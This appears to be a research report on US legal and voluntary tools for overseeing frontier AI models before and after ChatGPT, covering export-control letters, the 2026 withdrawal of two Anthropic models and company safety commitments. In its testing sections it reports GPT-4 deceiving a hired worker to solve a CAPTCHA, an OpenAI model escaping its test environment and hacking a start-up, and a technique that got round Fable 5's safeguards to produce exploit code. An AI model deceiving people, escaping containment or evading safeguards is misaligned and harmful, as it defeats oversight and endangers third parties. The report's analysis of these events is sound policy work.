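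None of these changes concerns reports on AI models. Congress could have used the renewal to settle whether section 705 covers them, but the House bill does not. A future president who wanted such reports could rely on the same wording that Biden did.

### Whether the government could have required reports in 2021

The law was the same in 2021. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) gives section 705 in the same wording that the Commerce Department quoted four years later, including the sentence on industry studies. Obama's delegation was already nine years old. The department's surveys were already routine, and OMB.report holds what appears to be a 2009 file in which the department cited section 705 in connection with them.

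The defence justification would have been weaker in 2021. The department's proposed rule cited announcements by companies that were putting AI into military and security products, and the earliest dated one is from June 2022. In 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 was only a year old, and officials would have struggled to show that arms manufacturers needed general-purpose language models. They could have avoided this problem by surveying the AI industry more broadly, as the department did in 1994. A single survey of that kind, with questions about large training runs and computing clusters, would have been well within the department's usual practice. Quarterly reports would have been more open to challenge than a single survey, but no more so than in 2024. If anything, a lawsuit would have been riskier for the government after June 2022, when the Supreme Court decided *West Virginia v. EPA*, the major questions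 case that Mehra treats as the leading authority.

Deciding whom to ask would not have been difficult either, since a compute threshold was already workable and few developers would have crossed it. Sending questions to a handful of companies takes far fewer people than surveying 500 manufacturers, but judging the answers takes more expertise. An office used to asking about ball bearings would have had trouble telling whether a red-team result was alarming. Companies also had few such results to send in 2021.

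The government could have required most of these reports in 2021, namely those on training runs, clusters, ownership of weights and security. It could also have asked about safety tests, though it would have learned less from the answers. In this report's terms, the survey of January 2024 mostly reused an old power, and the quarterly rule adapted it by adding a standing duty and questions about safety. Baker had described the power in public, and the department could have drafted the questions in weeks, but no president in 2021 wanted the answers.

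## Whether existing trade law could stop a model's release

Under Section 705, officials could have learned in 2021 that a dangerous model was coming, but they would have had no power to stop its release. Of the laws in force before ChatGPT, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had the best claim to provide that power. It lets the government require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the Act to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release.

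### What the 2018 Act covers

American export controls had rested on emergency powers since 2001, when the previous statute lapsed. The 2018 Act gave the controls a permanent basis in statute and added a provision on "emerging and foundational technologies", now section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The president must run a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security, and the commerce secretary must then control their export. The secretary can publish a rule or, as an interim control, tell a particular company that it needs a licence.

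The Commerce Department began this process with its notice of November 2018, which had eleven AI headings. The one AI control that followed, in January 2020, covered only software specially designed to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data, and only if the software had a graphical interface for picking out the objects. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The department put the software into a holding category called 0Y521, which has been available since 2012 for items that no other entry on the control list covers. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that officials could use the same category for frontier models.

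Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa is. AI companies employ many such engineers, so a control on a model's weights would restrict who could work on the model in California.

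The export regulations exempt published information, including software that anyone can obtain without restriction. A developer that posts a model's weights publicly is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that sells them to a single foreign customer, even though the posted model is much harder to recall. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

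### Cloud customers and model weights

Before 2026, officials twice tried to extend trade powers from chips to what people do with them. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to carry out attacks. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. The commerce secretary would also be able to restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most American sanctions.

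Biden's order of October 2023 reused this scheme for AI, also requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. In January 2024, two and a half years after Trump's deadline, the department proposed a rule covering both the identity checks and the reports, but it never took effect.

The government had a presidential order on identifying foreign cloud customers 22 months before ChatGPT came out, and the delay in carrying it out had little to do with legal authority. But the scheme would not have helped stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model on its own servers.

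The January 2025 rule came closer, adding an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open-weight models. Its effect on closed models would also have been limited, because a company can keep the weights on American servers and sell foreign customers only the model's answers. In May 2025, days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It promised a replacement but, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted, did not indicate its form or timing. When the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, it had no list entry for AI models to rely on.

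### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government assess their most capable models before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* gives the assessment period as up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. An article of 8 June in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. It predicted that the courts would immediately block any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing.

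The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg, which obtained the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Its story also appeared in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

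Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company announced the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. On 30 June, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

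The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns.

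According to Anthropic's post of 30 June, Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said it then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the letter gave no reasons to weigh against it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

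On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before broad release. Trump's order of 2 June had invited developers to do much the same voluntarily.

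### The letter's legal basis

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Exporters call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received one in August 2022, weeks before the October chip rule. Applying this method to people who use a model over the internet was new, and lawyers have raised several objections.

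The most serious is that using a model may not be an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such access within the law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the existing authority insufficient. (Legislators do sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt rather than fill a gap.)

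The department would probably answer that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a competitor can copy the model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies, a process known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay persuasively compares this to reverse-engineering software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If that possibility does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make answering a question an export.

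It is also unclear what technology the letter controlled. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name an item. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might qualify, such as one explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool. That would avoid the problem of access, since the user receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including for ordinary tasks such as help with spreadsheets.

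Another difficulty with the military-intelligence provision is that it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026).

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice steps before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. This argument works better for the military-intelligence ground than for the emerging-technology ground, because the Act has departments identify emerging technologies together before the secretary controls them.

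Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. The objections make it look weaker than that when applied to ordinary users, but it still looks strong when applied to the weights. No court is known to have ruled on it, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several writers concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing system for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on 26 June, after OpenAI had limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's case to show that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

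The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version of the argument. The think tank, which is hostile to the administration, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

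The description is almost literally true of Anthropic, since Lutnick's letter required a licence. OpenAI didn't need one, and it is unclear how much it agreed out of fear and how much because it shared the government's concern. The arrangement also lacked the features that make a licensing system predictable, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, but in mid-October Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished.

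Export law is also an awkward basis for a general safety system because it applies only when there is a foreign recipient. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a technology start-up. A Democratic and a Republican congressman responded with a bill to create a dedicated shutdown power, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A model that gets out of control inside an American laboratory has not been exported, so Lutnick's letter would be a poor precedent for stopping it.

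### Could the government have done this in 2021?

Nearly all the legal texts were in place by 2021. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, and section 744.22 took effect in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT. The main legal doubt, about software offered over the internet, was also the same as in 2026. OpenAI offered GPT-3 that way, as Anthropic did Fable 5, and the bureau's opinions on cloud software were many years old. If the 2026 letter was lawful, the government had most of the necessary authority in 2021. If it was unlawful, the episode shows only that a company obeyed a doubtful order. That is weaker evidence that the tools existed, though a threat that companies obey is of some use to a government.

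In 2021, no model had yet frightened officials. For most of the tools of 2023, this would affect only officials' motive to act. Here it also affects their legal power to act, because section 744.22(b) requires an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown thought that the reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's models gave a factual basis for finding such a risk. Officials would have struggled to make that case about GPT-3. The emerging-technology provision would have served them better, since its test is whether a technology is essential to national security, and the department had put AI on its list of candidates in 2018. But that route required agreement between departments, and the comments on the 2018 notice show how much resistance a broad AI control would have met.

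Nobody had tried to use export law in this way, and Fischer and colleagues did not suggest it in their March 2021 review of export controls on AI. This is only weak evidence that the tool was unavailable. The Act was almost eight years old by June 2026, yet the prediction in Just Security on 8 June suggests that even specialists did not foresee what the department would do four days later. The bureau's shortage of money would not have prevented it from sending a letter to one company, since that needs few staff and no rule-making.

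An export order would have had less practical effect on GPT-3, however. In early 2021 OpenAI still approved GPT-3's customers individually, so it could probably have turned away foreign applicants and kept serving Americans. Anthropic had to shut down because it had a mass market and no nationality checks. An order would have had even less effect on developers who published their weights. In June 2021 the research group EleutherAI posted GPT-J, a smaller model of the same kind as GPT-3, for anyone to download, which put it within the exemption for published software.

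In 2021, officials could therefore have adapted existing export law to delay foreign access to a closed model, though on uncertain legal grounds. This weakens the broad claim that governments had no tools more than the legal version of that claim, which concerns control over developers at home. The government would have needed a different statute in 2021 to keep a model from American users, and it still needed one in 2026.

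## Voluntary testing commitments, and whether there were tests to promise

A government that cannot forbid a release needs no statute to ask the developer to test the model first, so negotiated promises are the hardest case for the lack-of-levers explanation to account for. A gap in the law cannot explain why the White House had no testing promises from AI companies before July 2023. Either there were no tests worth promising, or the companies would have refused, or nobody in government pressed them.

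### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the July 2023 promises. Most of them resemble something that a signatory or the wider software industry was already doing.

| Promise | What the companies undertook | Earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test major new public releases, partly with independent experts, for weapons risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and social harms such as bias | OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 from August 2022 |
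| Information sharing | Join or create a forum for safety standards and news of emerging risks | Cybersecurity information-sharing centres, from the late 1990s |
| Security of weights | Give access to unreleased weights only to staff who need it, and look for insider threats | Ordinary protection of trade secrets |
| Outside reporting | Offer bounties or prizes to people who report flaws | Software bug bounties, from the 1990s |
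| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images | C2PA, an industry standards group that Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021 |
| Public reports | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | "Model cards", which Google researchers proposed in 2018 |
| Research on social risks | Support safety research, privacy and the protection of children | Existing research and moderation teams |
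| Social benefits | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | Existing corporate programmes |

Of the commitments, the promise to red-team matters most for catastrophic risk. It covers subjects similar to those in the safety report OpenAI had published with GPT-4 four months earlier, which included weapons, cybersecurity, self-replication and the use of other software. So OpenAI, one of the seven signatories, had already done much of what the group promised to do.

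The promise was also narrow. In July it covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which exempted GPT-4 and any later model that merely matched it. The companies did not say how much testing was enough or promise to hold back a model that did badly. They called model testing "an open area of scientific inquiry" and committed to advancing it.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI also joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The July wording would have required little of a company whose models lagged behind GPT-4, so the White House changed the scope for this round to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies said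 they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody cancelled them when Trump revoked Biden's order.

### The arrangements at Bletchley

Under the July text, companies chose the tests and the testers. At Bletchley Park on 2 November, governments claimed a role in choosing both. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union, and ten companies or company divisions, including two newcomers, Mistral AI and xAI. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before but is not listed.

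The participants agreed on the need to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders ran these tests on models developed in their own countries. They planned to invest in their own testers, work towards common methods, and share results with other countries where this was safe. Britain's new safety institute was to have its evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. In a press release, the UK government called this a move away from relying solely on companies to judge safety.

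The statement does not oblige companies to hand over models, and it includes no deadline and no procedure for a bad result. The companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing but did not promise them access. Governments gained a publicly agreed expectation that they would be allowed to test models, before most of them had anyone who could do so.

### Earlier voluntary schemes

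Governments had made similar bargains with researchers and companies before. The cryptographers' agreement with the National Security Agency, which Fischer and colleagues compared with possible screening of AI papers, began with a dispute over what researchers could disclose. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that in 1977 an agency employee, apparently on his own initiative, wrote to an engineering society warning that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break arms export law. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, to keep his own encryption device secret under threat of prison, but it lifted the order within months.

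In 1980 the American Council on Education brought together nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the agency's general counsel, to find a compromise. They rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary scheme. The agency would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal, and would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, but they were free to ignore the whole process. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

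By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and the NSA knew the subject as well as they did. Fischer and colleagues had similar doubts about AI, and expected very few researchers to submit papers voluntarily unless the risks became much more immediate and severe. Those doubts are convincing for papers, but only a handful of companies were training the largest models, and they released a few each year. On numbers alone, frontier models were therefore closer to cryptography than to AI research as a whole. However, the government lacked an agency that knew AI as well as the NSA knew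 cryptography.

Their inventory of ten powers includes only formal powers based on law or regulation and leaves out informal influence. It therefore also omits negotiated promises, which were the first tool the White House used.

American guidance on synthetic DNA is a closer match, because it concerns companies whose products could help someone make a biological weapon. *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in October 2010, recommended that sellers check both the customer and the sequence ordered. If either check raised a concern, sellers were to ask further questions, then contact the government if the answers did not resolve it. The guidance was voluntary, although parts of it referred to binding rules on dangerous pathogens and exports.

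The department's 2009 draft exempted orders shorter than 200 base pairs, the units of a DNA sequence. Commenters replied that the limit had no scientific basis and that most providers already screened every order, so the department dropped it. Officials thus raised their recommended standard to match what the industry was already doing. They also went ahead without a complete way to measure danger. Some commenters wanted companies to screen for any harmful gene, but the department answered that biologists did not know enough to define one consistently. It instead recommended matching orders against official lists of pathogens and toxins. The department began consulting on a revision in August 2020 and announced the result on 13 October 2023 (Department of Health and Human Services, 2023), a little over two weeks before Biden signed his order on AI.

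In June 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published recommendations for the industry. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) advised developers to publish rules of use and enforce them, for instance by filtering content and watching for unusual activity. It also recommended "comprehensive model evaluation", documentation of known weaknesses, and publication of lessons about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support. Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had already said in a 2021 article, quoted in Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022*, that the leading developers had a responsibility to set norms for others.

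Four of the seven companies at the White House in July 2023 had written or endorsed a voluntary code a year earlier. That code was weaker on catastrophic risks. Its examples of misuse were spam, fraud and fake grassroots campaigns, and it did not mention weapons, self-replication, outside testers or the theft of model weights.

### When breaking a promise is unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* gives the legal standard for deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means that it could affect what the consumer does. The FTC has had this power since 1938, and since the late 1990s has used it against websites that broke their own privacy policies. No law required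 most of those companies to publish a privacy policy, but once they had, they could not lawfully mislead people about whether they followed it.

Four days after the White House announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* that the FTC could enforce the AI promises too. If a company advertises that independent experts test every major model, then releases one that no outside expert has tested, a hospital or bank that chose the model partly because of that promise has grounds to say the company misled it. The FTC could order the company to stop, and the company would face heavy fines if it broke the order.

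A breach is hard to prove when the promise is vague. A company that promised two weeks of outside testing for biological risks would clearly break that promise by not providing it, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to "commit generally" to empowering safety teams. The FTC would also have to show that the broken promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a promise about privacy than for one about a programme to catch disloyal employees. A company can also announce that it is withdrawing a promise, after which nobody can reasonably rely on it.

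The FTC has so far applied the law to claims about AI that are easier to check. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* describes a settlement with Workado over performance claims for its AI content detector, and quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saying that the commission should for now confine itself to enforcing existing laws. On 1 July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement on companies that steer their models' behaviour against consumers' reasonable expectations. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed what the major AI providers had told the public and concluded that the FTC might lack a viable basis for acting under that proposal. There is no known FTC case over the July 2023 commitments. The FTC had long had the legal power to act, but the White House text contained little that it could enforce.

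### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Developers were testing language models for dangerous uses well before ChatGPT, at first mainly for their effect on readers. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published a small version at once and larger ones over the next nine months, and gave outside researchers access in the meantime. A team at Cornell measured how credible readers found the model's news stories, and one at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing to see if it would produce convincing propaganda. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the precautions excessive for such a weak model, but OpenAI had arranged for outsiders to test it for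 a specific harm before it decided on the model's release.

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors, publicly proposed making this routine. It recommended that developers run red-team exercises on their systems and share what they learned about running them. It also recommended bounties for finding safety flaws, third-party audits, and sharing information about AI incidents. The 2023 White House text contains versions of all of these except the audits.

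Over the next two years the tests became more varied. In May 2021 a CSET team led by Ben Buchanan published a study of GPT-3 and disinformation. The team had the model write short messages against sanctions on China, picked the best ones, and showed them to Americans in a survey. The share who opposed sanctions doubled. Two months later OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a model trained to write computer programs. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI also considered whether Codex would help people write malicious software, and concluded that it did not materially lower the barrier to doing so. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used one language model to generate attacks on another, and Anthropic published almost 39,000 attacks that hired testers had tried on its models.

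OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reviewed two years of selling access to the company's models. It reported that misuse often took different forms from those OpenAI had feared most. It also acknowledged that existing evaluations had limitations, which OpenAI was trying to address with new benchmarks.

Testing changed with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to attack it. By the model's release in March 2023, the company had recruited more than fifty, including specialists in cybersecurity, chemistry and international security. One tester connected the model to tools for searching the scientific literature and buying chemicals. The model found a purchasable substitute for a known drug, and someone could use the same method for a poison. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could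 acquire resources and copy itself. The organisation broke this task into steps, such as setting up a model on a new server or persuading a person to help. In the best-known episode, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, though researchers carried out some of the steps for it. The organisation's preliminary finding was that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own, but it had not tested the final version.

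Most of the risk areas in the July 2023 promise therefore go back to a project that OpenAI began three months before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI finished the project after the release, but the public reaction to ChatGPT cannot have been why it started the work.

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and twenty co-authors set out the theory in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The co-authors came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups, and they included Whittlestone and Clark, who in 2021 had urged governments to monitor AI. The paper distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to do harm when nobody intends it. It listed nine capabilities to test for, including hacking, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons and escaping human control. It recommended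 that developers test before and during training as well as before release, and that they let outsiders test too. Much of the paper describes what evaluators ought to build, so ministers who read it at the time would have learned what to ask for but would not have found a finished set of tests.

### What testers could have found in 2021

An official who wanted GPT-3 tested in 2021 could have had a competent assessment of its disinformation risk, because Buchanan's team produced one. OpenAI's work on Codex would have been adequate for hacking. Neither model looked likely to cause a catastrophe. GPT-3 wrote fluent short articles, which readers in OpenAI's experiment told apart from human ones only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. But it became less coherent in longer texts, invented facts, and could process only about 1,500 words at once.

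Nobody had published a test of whether a language model could help make a biological weapon, but the obvious design was an old one. One group plans the steps using the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. OpenAI ran such an experiment with a hundred participants and published it in January 2024. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The design didn't depend on an advance in AI. It needed people who know which steps are hard and can be trusted with the answers. Such people are scarce, and the US government employs more of them than any AI company does.

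A self-replication test would have been harder to set up in 2021, and officials would have learned less from it. The Alignment Research Center gave GPT-4 a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. With GPT-3, such a program would have produced confused output after a few steps.

The tests available in 2021 were patchy, and tests for the most alarming dangers were missing, partly because no model yet made them worth running. This gives some support to the measurement version of the lack-of-levers view, but not much. In 2023, companies promised to test for biological and self-replication risks even though those methods were also immature, as they acknowledged in the text of their commitments. A similar promise in 2021, to test each new model for the dangers experts considered plausible and publish the results, would have produced dull reports for a year or two, but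 it would also have given the testers practice before GPT-4.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of the July 2023 promises. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had external red-teaming, and scored all 16 signatories on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

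Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight companies that joined in September averaged 45.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitments. They were also the only companies for which Wang and colleagues found evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US safety institute. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI content, is inflated because any company that makes no audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

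Companies scored worst on securing their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none had full marks. (The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The study's method matters most here, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Only the promise about public reports required companies to publish anything. The results are therefore a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of what companies did.

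The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies in June 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did better because the promises already fit how they worked. If so, the White House mostly recorded existing practice, as health officials had done with DNA screening.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises that were stronger in wording than the earlier ones. They agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk, to publish their plans for staying below them, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model. Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had not published a plan by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the existing plans had been announced only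 that year.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these plans on 65 criteria drawn partly from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural for a young field. But they found the wording so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

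Companies have also been rewriting the plans. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the same twelve companies' plans and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes that altered what a company was bound to do, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. They left 64 per cent of the changes unannounced on a strict reading, and 30 per cent on a lenient one. They were more likely to leave a weakening unannounced (70 per cent on the strict reading) than a strengthening (52 per cent).

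These figures warrant some caution. Zhu counted a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no second person coded them independently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the twelve companies and has more versions in the collection than any other. It is also the only one to have published marked-up copies showing every change. The preference for announcing good news is large enough that moderate coding errors would probably not remove it.

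The most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is harsher. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July report, using evidence up to 3 June. No company scored above a C+ for risk assessment, and four failed that category. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Mistral and xAI, the newcomers at Bletchley, failed overall.

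The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not affect the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

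### Whether companies would have promised earlier

Someone who believes that governments lacked tools can answer that voluntary commitments depend on companies being willing to make them. On this view, the White House got its commitments in July 2023 because the companies had come to want them, and an official who had asked in 2021 would have got none.

Companies had more reason to agree in 2023. The public was alarmed, senators were discussing licences, and Altman had just asked Congress for regulation. When the White House announced the promises, it said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. A company that signed could hope to influence both, and its main rivals made the same promise that day, so signing would not put it at a disadvantage.

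The companies showed some willingness before ChatGPT. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 without being asked by the government, which somewhat hurt its reputation among researchers. In June 2022 three developers published a code of practice on their own initiative, and three others praised it. None of the sources on this period describes a company refusing an official's request for a testing promise. Much of what the companies signed in 2023 was close to what some of them already did, so it would have taken little persuasion to get an equivalent list in 2021 or 2022, though it would have been shorter, with less about weapons.

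Willingness also depends partly on the government. The cryptographers agreed to voluntary review after facing secrecy orders and talk of prosecution. The White House had made no similar threat to AI companies in 2021, but it could have, for example by telling them it would use section 705 to demand the same information. Once it sought voluntary commitments, it moved fast. Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, and 78 days later seven companies had signed.

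The answer is stronger for promises that cost a company money. No developer in 2021 would have seen much point in paying experts to check whether GPT-3 could copy itself, and a promise to cancel a profitable release would have been harder to get than a promise to test. The White House did not get a promise to cancel releases even in July 2023. Companies made that promise at Seoul ten months later, but by the summer of 2026 four of the largest had qualified or abandoned their own versions of it.

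## The safety institutes and the standards work before them

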